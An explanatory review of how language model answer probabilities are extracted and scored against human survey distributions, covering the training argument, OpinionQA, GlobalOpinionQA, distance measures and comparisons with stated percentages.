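# Using Language Model Log-Probabilities to Estimate How People Answer Multiple-Choice Questions

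## Model probabilities, model answers and shares of people

A language model is a program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If the passage is a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each answer option, and researchers often use these probabilities to estimate how a human population would answer. If the model assigns 60% to option A and 40% to option B, they estimate that about 60% of people would choose A.

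*Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for simulating survey samples this way. The researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, short descriptions based on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each presidential candidate's name as the next words. In the 2022 preprint, the average probability of a Republican vote in 2016 was 0.432, close to the share of 0.477 among the survey's participants.

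People now use the method for several purposes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used it to audit nine models, comparing them with the US public and 60 demographic groups on OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research polls. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) also mentions trying out a questionnaire before a large survey and simulating how people behave in a society of artificial agents. Market researchers buy "synthetic respondents", and test developers would like to predict how many students will choose each wrong option before any student takes the exam. An audit can study the model's probabilities whether or not they resemble any group's answers, but the other uses require them to match the shares of real people who choose each answer.

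### Where the model's numbers come from

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the token comes next. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a log-probability of about −0.51. To get a distribution over answers, a researcher takes the probabilities of the option tokens, such as "A" and "B", and rescales them so they sum to 1. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54, "B" 0.36 and all other tokens a combined 0.10, the log-probability distribution is 60% "A" and 40% "B".

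Developers train these models in stages, and the stage strongly affects how a model responds to a survey question. The first stage adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token in a huge body of text more probable. The resulting base model only continues text in the manner of its training data. Developers then usually train it further on examples of helpful answers to instructions, and after that reward it for replies that people, or a program used in their place, rate highly. This produces a post-trained model, the kind used in commercial chatbots. A base model might follow a survey question with an answer, another survey question or a paragraph of commentary, while a post-trained model will normally answer it or decline to.

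### Where the human numbers come from

A survey organisation defines a target population, recruits people from it and records one answer per person to each question. The human answer distribution is the share of people who chose each option. Because some people respond more readily than others, the organisation usually gives each respondent a weight. If young adults make up 30% of the population but only 15% of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. Santurkar and colleagues define an option's share as the total weight of the respondents who chose it, with all weights adding up to one.

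A human answer distribution describes how a specific population answered a particular wording of a question at a specific time. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that this human benchmark also contains errors from gaps in coverage, refusals to take part and mistakes in measurement, and that a mismatch between model and survey can come partly from the survey.

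### What "A 60%, B 40%" can mean

The same pair of numbers can describe a model's uncertainty about which answer fits, the frequency of each answer when the model replies many times, or the share of people who choose each answer. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, distinguish how likely one unknown person is to give an answer from how common that answer is in a population, and say that only data can show whether the two correspond.

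In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a 2022 survey that asked American adults whether the Earth is flat or round. They give the shares as 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. A well-informed model is almost certain of the answer and might put 99% on "round". If software draws the model's replies at random according to its probabilities, about 99 in 100 will be "round". If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), all 100 will be. Both figures are well above 80%, but the model is not at fault. Wagner and Abend argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not put 10% on a flat Earth just because 10% of people believe in one. A model that reproduced the survey shares would tell roughly one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

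A Pew survey from September 2017 asked whether men and women are similar or different when it comes to parenting, and 33.5% of respondents chose "similar". Wu and Xiao asked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, to predict the answer of a respondent drawn at random from that survey. Jev put 57.0% on "similar", which expresses its uncertainty about the answer. A program that simulated respondents by always taking Jev's likelier option would produce "similar" 100% of the time. On another question from the same survey, about men's and women's abilities at work, Jev's probability was 61.3% and the human share was 63.3%. The model's probability can be close to the human share, but a researcher who had only the 57.0% and the 61.3% could not have known which to trust.

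On questions of fact, a model is calibrated if, among all the questions where it puts 70% on its top answer, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models come close to this, even when the answer is a whole sentence. But this 70% is a proportion of questions, not of people, so a perfectly calibrated model could put 70% on an answer that everyone would give or that hardly anyone would.

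There is little evidence that models are uncertain about the same items that divide people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares how much people's emotion labels for a text vary with how much a model's do. For four general-purpose models, the rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, where 1 would mean that models and people rank the texts identically. A smaller model trained specifically on such labels reached 0.47. Model uncertainty and human disagreement are therefore somewhat related, but too weakly to infer one from the other.

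Repeated answers have a different problem, which is that they usually vary less than answers from different people, even when the prompt describes a person to imitate (a persona prompt). Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, say much of the field assumes, without stating it, that a model's answer is a random draw from the people who fit the description. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey. Answers from repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for what their profiles explain. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in 57% of them all 50 answers were the same. Newer models seem to have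 the same problem. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), where people and models rated how likely various statements were, models' repeated ratings almost never varied as much as people's.

Hou and Wang note that repeating a question measures the model's own behaviour more precisely but does not narrow the gap between the model and the population.

A model's probabilities for the answer options can closely match how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly. If the reply is a single token and the software draws it according to the unmodified probabilities, the two differ only by chance. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports close agreement on questions from the World Values Survey and recommends the probabilities because they take far less computing. The lower computing requirement is a good reason to prefer the probabilities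 to many repeated answers, but the agreement is not evidence that either resembles the public's answers.

When a prompt asks what share of a group would choose each option, a model can also write percentages as text, such as "A 60%, B 40%". Liu and colleagues treat these stated percentages as a record of what the model has learned about the group, and the log-probability distribution as a record of what the model itself would answer in the group's place. The stated percentages and the log-probabilities had different top answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models.

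### Why the probabilities might match the population anyway

There is a reasonable argument, based on how base models learn, for expecting a model's probabilities to equal shares of people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that if many internet users answer the same question in the training text, training encourages the model to produce each answer "in proportion to the population".

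An idealised case shows how this works. Suppose the training text consists of transcripts. Each contains a question, its options and the answer of one person drawn at random from the population, with nothing to reveal who the person is. Write pₖ for the share of the population that chooses option k, and qₖ for the probability that the model gives it. Training minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which for one transcript is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer in it. Averaged over many transcripts, the loss is

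L(q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the human answers, measures how spread out they are and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the KL divergence, measures how badly q predicts p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when every qₖ equals pₖ.

If 60% of people choose A and the rest choose B, a model that puts 0.6 on A has an average log loss of 0.673. Putting 0.5 on A gives 0.693. Putting 0.9 on A gives 0.984, because the loss is large on the four in ten transcripts that end in B. Hou and Wang show that squared-error loss is also lowest when the forecast equals the population share.

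The argument extends to groups. If each transcript opens with the person's age, party and state, the model predicts best when its probability for each answer equals that answer's share among people who fit the description. *Out of One, Many* depends on this step. If the model's probabilities match the shares for each description, a researcher can average them over the descriptions of respondents in a representative survey to estimate the shares in the whole population.

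The argument shows that training moves a model's probabilities towards the shares found in its training text. Whether those are also shares of people depends on the text. Calibration on factual questions arises in the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues reason that if a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where it put 70% on its answer, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from such answers, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument. The probability that minimizes loss is therefore an answer's chance of being correct when it follows an exam question, but the share of respondents who give it when it follows an interviewer's question.

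Even a model that achieves the lowest possible expected loss can give an even distribution when people largely agree, because it doesn't know which answer they prefer. Suppose a model cannot tell whether 90% of people choose A or 90% choose B. If both are equally likely, it minimizes its expected loss by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each answer, although neither population is evenly split.

### What the argument assumes

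Real training text differs from a random sample of respondents because some people write far more than others, and people write more about what strikes them as unusual. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Surveys correct for uneven participation through sampling and weights, but text from the web gets no comparable correction. The text also spans many years. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models with Pew answers from 2019, while the models' training text ran into 2024 and 2025. They note that it is unclear which period's opinions such a model reproduces.

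The prompt also has to resemble the relevant part of that text. In Wagner and Abend's example, a base model's probability for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should be close to how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is the most common continuation, and its probability should be close to 1. The two prompts look equivalent but should produce different distributions. A survey question with lettered options probably has the same problem, because it looks so much like an exam question, and exam questions tend to be followed by the correct answer.

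Finally, training after the first stage must not push the model towards another goal. Suppose that 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and that the model now earns a reward for each correct guess about a random person. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it will be right in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always answers A, it will be right in 60%. The model therefore earns the most reward by putting all the probability on A, whereas under cross-entropy it does best by putting 0.6 there. Wagner and Abend explain that post-training with rewards works in this way. The reward goes to single replies, never to a distribution, and an added penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier probabilities. They conclude that it is a category error to call post-trained models overconfident, since their probabilities were never supposed to match the chance of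 being right. Sorensen and colleagues likewise say that later training lacks the property that the cross-entropy argument depends on, and in their tests it mostly moved models further from human answers.

The argument therefore applies far better to base models than to the chatbots that most people use. But researchers who want to study the strongest systems have to use the chatbot versions, because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues observe, the developers do not release the base models.

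## Extracting the distribution and scoring it against survey data

Most researchers who read answer probabilities from a language model follow the procedure Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA. The arithmetic takes only a few lines of code, but decisions such as how to handle refusals and which distance to report can affect the result more than the arithmetic does.

### From the prompt to a distribution

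The prompt starts with "Question:" and the survey's own wording. The options follow on separate lines, lettered A, B, C and so on, in the order the survey designers chose. The last line is "Answer:", so a letter is the natural continuation. A typical question asks how much the ease of buying guns legally contributes to gun violence, with options from "A great deal" (A) to "Not at all" (D), plus "Refused" (E).

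To estimate how a particular group would answer, a researcher puts a persona prompt before the question. The prompt can identify the group through the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, a short self-description ("In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat"), or an instruction to answer as a Democrat would.

Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the next step with text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. Its log-probabilities for the gun question are −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising e to each of these powers gives a probability of 0.549 for A, 0.449 for B, and about two in a million for C and D together. If ℓₖ is the log-probability of option k, its share after rescaling is

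qₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The gun question comes out at 55% A and 45% B, with almost nothing on the other two.

Some software returns logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, instead of log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant cancels in the formula's division, so logits and log-probabilities give the same distribution.

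This sum excludes "Refused" because that answer has no natural place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Santurkar and colleagues compute its probability separately, as the probability of E divided by the total for A to E, and compare it with the share of people who refused. People refused 1.5% of the time. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 came close, at 2.0%, but the four base models assigned it between 13% and 21%. These higher figures probably don't reflect reluctance to answer, since a model that gave all five letters nearly equal probability would assign about 20% to each.

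Refusals can also account for part of a model's error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to distribute 1,000 imagined respondents over the options of Pew questions. It placed 5.1% of them in "Refused", compared with 0.7% of real people, and this difference could explain up to about a fifth of its error.

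In an invented example, a question has four options, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and the model gives their letters log-probabilities of −0.20, −1.97, −3.51 and −4.61. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of 0.819, 0.139, 0.030 and 0.010, which add up to 0.998. Dividing each by 0.998 gives 82%, 14%, 3% and 1%. In the survey, 40% of respondents chose the first option, 35% the second, 15% the third and 10% the fourth. The model ranks the options correctly but puts far too much probability on the first.

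### Choices that change the numbers

The four letters receive nearly all the probability in the example, but this isn't always the case. Santurkar and colleagues found that the total probability on the answer letters varied widely between models. It was high for the feedback-tuned models and averaged at least 30% for every model. If the letters receive only 30%, rescaling more than triples each letter's probability, and the result describes only the continuations that begin with a letter. The other 70% may include answers in words, comments on the question or a new question, and the worded answers may not divide among the options in the same way. Researchers should therefore report the total alongside the distribution.

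In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wrote the start of the model's reply themselves. Their prompt ends partway through a sentence in which the model names the option it would pick if it had to, just after an opening bracket, so the next token almost has to be a letter. This makes the letter probabilities easy to read, but a chatbot replying freely may give a different answer from the one its first-token probabilities favour.

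Many language models have separate tokens for "A" and " A", with a leading space. A program that looks up the wrong one can report a tiny probability for an option even when the model gives the other token a high probability.

A researcher can also score the words of each option instead of its letter. *Out of One, Many* did this with the names of presidential candidates. If an option has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the ones before it. For example, if the three tokens of "Not at all" have log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.3 and −0.1, the total is −1.6, which is a probability of 0.20. A one-token option with a log-probability of −1.4 has a higher probability, 0.25.

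Every additional token can only lower the total log-probability, so long options are at a disadvantage. Some researchers compensate by dividing by the number of tokens, which gives averages of −0.53 for "Not at all" and −1.4 for the other option and reverses their ranking. Neither method is clearly correct. Scoring the text also misses probability that the model puts on synonyms, such as "a lot" where the survey has "a great deal". Scoring the option letters instead avoids both problems, although models often favour particular letters or positions.

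In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) scores short answer phrases for questions from the World Values Survey. Results from single prompts were unstable, so Johnson averages over several paraphrases of each question and then corrects for the model's general preference for some phrases over others.

Some companies' APIs return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so an option letter may be missing from the list. In 2023 the limit was 100 tokens at OpenAI and 10 at AI21 Labs. A missing letter's probability can't exceed that of the least likely listed token, or the probability left over after adding up all the listed tokens. Santurkar and colleagues assign it the smaller of these two limits. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.997 and the lowest is 0.004, a missing "D" gets 0.003, though its true probability could be far lower.

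Several of the strongest commercial models now offer no log-probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer without reasoning first, do return them, and that the 20 most likely tokens included every option letter of a sample question. The newer GPT-5.5 does not return them, and Anthropic's interface does not provide them for any model. Even if a model that reasons first did return log-probabilities, those at the answer would depend on the particular reasoning it had just written. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read the probability of every token, so log-probability studies increasingly depend on such models.

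In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) said they used stated percentages because of this dependence on access and because log-probabilities are poorly calibrated.

### Measuring the distance

Write pₖ for the share of people who chose option k and qₖ for the model's share, as before. The simplest measure of the gap is the total variation distance:

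TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

In the example, the differences are 0.42, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.09. They add up to 0.84, and half the sum is 0.42. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe half the sum as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match, which here is 42 in every 100.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far those people would have to move. It applies to options in a fixed order, with neighbouring options one step apart. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a convenient formula for it, which uses cumulative shares. With Pₖ for the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, Qₖ for the model's equivalent, and N options,

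W(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁|, with n = N

The model puts 42 percentage points too many on the first option. All 42 must move to the second option, where 21 stay. The other 21 move on to the third, where 12 stay, and the remaining 9 move on to the fourth. The distance is 0.42 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.72 steps.

OpinionQA's alignment score rescales this distance so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible result. The largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, which occurs when all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's probability is at the other. The score for one question is therefore

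alignment = 1 − W(p, q) / (N − 1)

and the score for a model is the average over all questions. In the example it is 1 − 0.72/3 = 0.76.

The KL divergence, which also appears in the argument about training, is

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

It comes to 0.51 in the example. Durmus and colleagues use a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, calculates the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score.

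None of these numbers means much alone, so the table also gives the scores of the uniform baseline, which puts 25% on every option.

| Measure | Model (82/14/3/1) | Uniform baseline (25/25/25/25) | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance, in steps | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Alignment score | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0 |
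| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1 |

The uniform baseline has the best score in every row, although it contains no information about the question or the people. An alignment score of 0.76 is lower than the 0.82 that comes from giving every option the same probability.

### When each measure misleads

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "A great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount" and one that puts it all on "Not at all" both get the worst possible distance, 1, though the first is much closer to the truth. Their alignment scores are 0.67 and 0, respectively. In the worked example, a forecast of 15/60/15/10 has the same total variation distance as the uniform baseline, 0.25, but a better alignment score, 0.92, because it misplaces people by only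 one step on the scale.

The Wasserstein distance loses that advantage when the options have no order. If a question asks for a person's religion or preferred candidate, the distance depends on the arbitrary order in which the survey lists the answers. Even when the options are ordered, it assumes equal steps between them, so going from "A great deal" to "A fair amount" counts the same as going from "Not too much" to "Not at all". Options such as "Neither good nor bad" also need a position on the scale. When one comes last in the list, Santurkar and colleagues give it the average position of the others, so "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

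The Wasserstein distance also penalises forecasts in the middle of the scale only lightly. Suppose half of the public answers "A great deal" and the other half "Not at all", while the model divides its probability equally between the two middle options. The model has put all its probability on answers that nobody gave. Its total variation distance is 1, but its alignment score is 0.67, which could badly mislead a researcher studying polarisation. Grief-Albert and colleagues sensibly report both measures.

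Alignment scores also tend to look high. The uniform baseline, which is an uninformed guess, scores lowest when everyone chooses the same end of the scale. Its probability is then on average half the length of the scale from that end, which gives a score of 0.5. The baseline therefore always scores between 0.5 and 1, and a model needs to beat the baseline's score on the same questions.

The KL divergence has the opposite fault: it is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the model in the example gave the fourth option 0.01% instead of 1%, and the first option gained the difference, the total variation distance would rise only from 0.42 to 0.43, while the KL divergence would almost double, from 0.51 to 0.96. If the model gave the fourth option zero, the KL divergence would be infinite. The KL divergence is therefore a poor choice when some probabilities are known only as upper limits because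 their letters are missing from an interface's list.

The same sensitivity can be useful in training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) trains models to minimise KL(p‖q) because this loss heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to an answer that many people choose. The paper then scores their predictions with the Wasserstein distance.

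Some studies only check whether the model's most likely answer is also the most popular one. The model in the worked example passes this test perfectly. Suh and colleagues found a real case where the test and the distance conflict. Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models trained on texts from different communities, got the top answer wrong on 55.6% of OpinionQA items, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its average Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than the uniform baseline's 0.178.

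### The best score a model could get

Even a model that gave the exact population shares would not score perfectly, because the survey covers only a sample, whose answers differ slightly from the population's. With the shares in the worked example and respondents drawn at random, such a model's total variation distance from the survey would average about 0.02 for a sample of 1,000 people and about 0.14 for a sample of 20.

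Researchers estimate this limit by resampling the human data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a standard method, the bootstrap. The researchers draw a new set of responses at random from the original set, allowing the same response to be drawn more than once, and measure the new set's distance from the original. They repeat this 100 times and average the distances. A model whose distance is no larger than this average is as close to the survey as the data can show.

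On 500 OpinionQA questions and 22 demographic groups, Suh and colleagues got an average Wasserstein distance of 0.031 for resampled people and 0.178 for the uniform baseline. Judging by the size of these numbers, they probably divide the distance by the length of the scale, as the alignment score does. They then tested four base models with three kinds of persona prompt each, reading the probabilities of the option letters. The distances ranged from 0.138 to 0.209, and five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt did worse than the uniform baseline.

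The best result came from Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, when the prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier question. Its score was 27% of the way from the uniform baseline's score to that of the resampled people. The same model also had the worst score, 0.209, when prompted to answer as a member of the group. Rewording the persona prompt therefore changed the model's score by more than the difference between the best score and the uniform baseline's.

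The limit varies between groups because some have fewer respondents. Suh and colleagues put it at 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who did not finish high school. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses World Values Survey data in which some combinations of country, sex, age and education have only 15 respondents and others have 350. To find the groups a model represents worst, the paper ranks them by the lower end of a confidence interval for the distance, so that a small group does not come first by chance.

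Rennard and Xypolopoulos show that small samples can produce a false finding. They compared simulated answers with survey answers from groups defined by up to three characteristics, and the rarest combinations seemed to have the largest errors. For Republican atheists, the total variation distance was 0.277. About 0.099 of this came from the group's small sample size, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than the average for a typical combination. After they subtracted this sampling error, the models were no worse at simulating people with rare combinations than people with common ones.

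The same researchers estimated the limit by splitting each group's respondents into two random halves and measuring the distance between them. The average was 0.079 for groups with one characteristic, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The halves differ from each other by about twice as much as the full sample differs from the population, because each half has fewer people and both contain error. These figures are therefore not interchangeable with bootstrap estimates, and they set a generous standard. GPT-4o-mini's errors were still about 1.8 to 2.7 times as large as the distances between halves.

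Scores from different studies are hard to compare without these reference points. Liu and colleagues used OpinionQA's alignment score on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries, and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.86 when it stated its estimates as percentages. Every model OpinionQA tested in 2023 scored lower, but the questions, countries and way of asking were different. Without the uniform baseline for the same 144 questions, we cannot tell how much of the 0.86 reflects knowledge of people's opinions.

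### OpinionQA

OpinionQA consists of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls run between 2017 and 2021. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models on it, all from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The models are long obsolete and the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they shaped how later studies approached the problem.

All 60 demographic groups gave answers closer to the public's than any model did. On most topics, the models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other.

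OpenAI's base models scored better than the versions it trained on human feedback. Compared with the answers of political moderates, for example, the base models ada and davinci scored 0.82 and 0.79, while the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The same kind of training made little difference at AI21 Labs, where the score went from 0.810 to 0.804.

The success of ada is a reason for caution about the score itself. It was the smallest of the nine models, yet it scored higher than davinci, which had 500 times as many parameters. A plausible explanation is that a weak model spreads its probability fairly evenly, and an even spread scores well for the same reason that the uniform baseline does. It seems unlikely that ada had learned more about American opinion. The study's random baseline would not have revealed the advantage of an even spread, because it picked a single option for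 each question. In the worked example, putting all the probability on a randomly chosen option would give an average alignment score of 0.58, while the uniform baseline gets 0.82.

At the other extreme, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its approval rating for President Joe Biden was over 99%. To find out whose opinion this resembled, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all of it was on the group's most popular answer. The model's answers were close to these sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion. A researcher who compared only top answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well, even though it left out the disagreement among them.

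The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the feedback-tuned OpenAI models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The differences were modest. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 when compared with liberals and 0.66 when compared with very conservative people, and part of any such gap can come from how evenly a group's answers are spread across the options. Persona prompts raised most models' scores a little, but models usually still did worse on the groups they had matched poorly without the prompts.

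Newer models' scores on OpinionQA are harder to interpret. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that the poll results are public and have probably entered the training text of recent models, which would inflate their scores. Opinions have also changed since the polls were conducted between 2017 and 2021, which would lower the score of a model that reflects current opinion.

### The extension to other countries

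Durmus and colleagues applied the method to 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, gives the unweighted share of respondents in each country who chose each option. They tested one model, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback and a written set of principles. The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't require ordered options, so they could keep answers such as "Don't know".

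The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

For some questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer even though people in every country were divided. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, which no single country's opinion could explain. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose that answer.

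Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer made its answers more similar to that country's on average, but did not reliably make them more varied. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model at first assigned 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% to "depends on the situation". When the prompt asked for a Russian's answer, the model assigned 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians choose, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% choose.

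## How log-probabilities compare with other ways of asking the model

The models in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA may fit poorly either because they learned little about what people think, or because they learned a good deal that doesn't show up in the probabilities of the option letters. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same model the same questions in several ways.

### The rival methods

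The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. A single reply gives the whole distribution, and the method works with any chatbot, even one whose interface doesn't return log-probabilities.

A model can also write a sequence of simulated answers, such as 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group had replied. The researcher then counts the letters. Each letter can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can balance the sequence, for example by writing a B after a run of As.

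Repeated sampling collects one answer from each independent run, so the model cannot balance its answers across runs. If the reply is a single letter, the answer counts approach the log-probability distribution with more runs and have the same faults. Researchers therefore often describe a different person in each run and rely on the differences between these people to spread out the answers.

Finally, software can restrict the reply to a fixed format, such as a short record with one field that accepts only the survey's options. This guarantees a usable answer but gives only one answer per run, so the researcher still has to count answers over many runs or many simulated people. In some versions the model writes its reasoning before it fills in the field. In others it answers freely, then matches its answer to one of the options in response to a second prompt.

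### Group opinions from five models

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared raw log-probabilities with stated percentages and with sequences of 30 answers. The study used five post-trained models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The first test required no knowledge of people. The prompt described a biased coin, gave its exact odds and asked the models to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a faithful simulation would give the token "H" a probability of 0.7. The log-probabilities were far from the odds in the prompt. The results were much closer when the models stated the odds as percentages or wrote out 30 flips.

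The prompt contained the answer, so missing information can't explain this failure. Repeated sampling would fail in the same way. The 30-flip sequence avoids the problem, even though its probabilities for individual flips are no more accurate. GPT-4's probability for heads varied with the position in the sequence, so the flips came out roughly right as a set.

The main comparison used three sets of questions. For the first, the researchers drew 100 from the OpinionQA questions on which groups disagree most, and asked about Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. The second was the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions that divided countries most. For the third, which was new, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a *New York Times* list, on a four-point scale. The researchers chose books because they wanted a topic where a person's group affects the answer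 less directly than in politics.

The study used two kinds of prompt to specify which group the model should simulate. A persona prompt named the group ("Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats"). A few-shot prompt also included worked examples, giving the actual share of the group that chose each answer on five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance averaged over both kinds of prompt and all three datasets. A lower distance means the model's estimates were closer to the group's real answers.

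| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Log-probabilities after temperature scaling | Raw log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.296 | 0.455 |

The uniform baseline scored 0.363. Every model beat it both when stating percentages and when generating a sequence, but raw log-probabilities did worse than the baseline in all three models that provided them.

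Raw scores can get this bad when a model puts all its probability on one option. Its total variation distance is then 1 minus the share of people who chose that option. GPT-4's score of 0.550 is what a model would get if it always put all its probability on an option that 45% of people chose.

The ranking of the models also depends on the method. Of the three, GPT-4 had the worst raw log-probabilities but the best stated percentages. A researcher who compared only log-probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 had learned the least about public opinion, when it had probably learned the most.

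For every model, the sequences were farther from the true distribution than the stated percentages were, with distances 9% (GPT-3.5) to 44% (Opus) larger. Meister and colleagues see this as a gap between what a model can describe and what it can simulate. Part of the gap comes from the small number of answers, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average distance of 0.115 from it.

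After temperature scaling, which flattens the probabilities using a single constant, GPT-3.5's log-probabilities scored almost as well as the percentages it stated, and GPT-4's scored slightly better than the sequences it generated. Both models' log-probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were more popular, and their main fault was that they concentrated too much probability on too few answers. These scores are optimistic, however, because the researchers chose each temperature to fit the same human answers they used for scoring.

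Llama's scaled score of 0.469 is odd because a very high temperature makes almost any distribution uniform, so the best temperature should not score worse than the baseline's 0.363. On GlobalOpinionQA, scaling worsened Llama's score from 0.455 to 0.491, although a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. The temperature search may have covered too narrow a range, or some options may have had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise. Either way, the result is weak evidence that Llama's log-probabilities contained no useful information.

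Raw log-probabilities did less badly on GlobalOpinionQA as a whole, scoring between 0.442 and 0.484 against 0.486 for the uniform baseline. The choice of questions probably helped. Many of the questions that divide countries produce near-consensus within a country. For example, 95% of Pakistanis in the data call drinking alcohol morally unacceptable. Only a forecast that puts most of its probability on one answer can do well on such a question. Stated percentages still scored clearly better, at 0.241 to 0.356.

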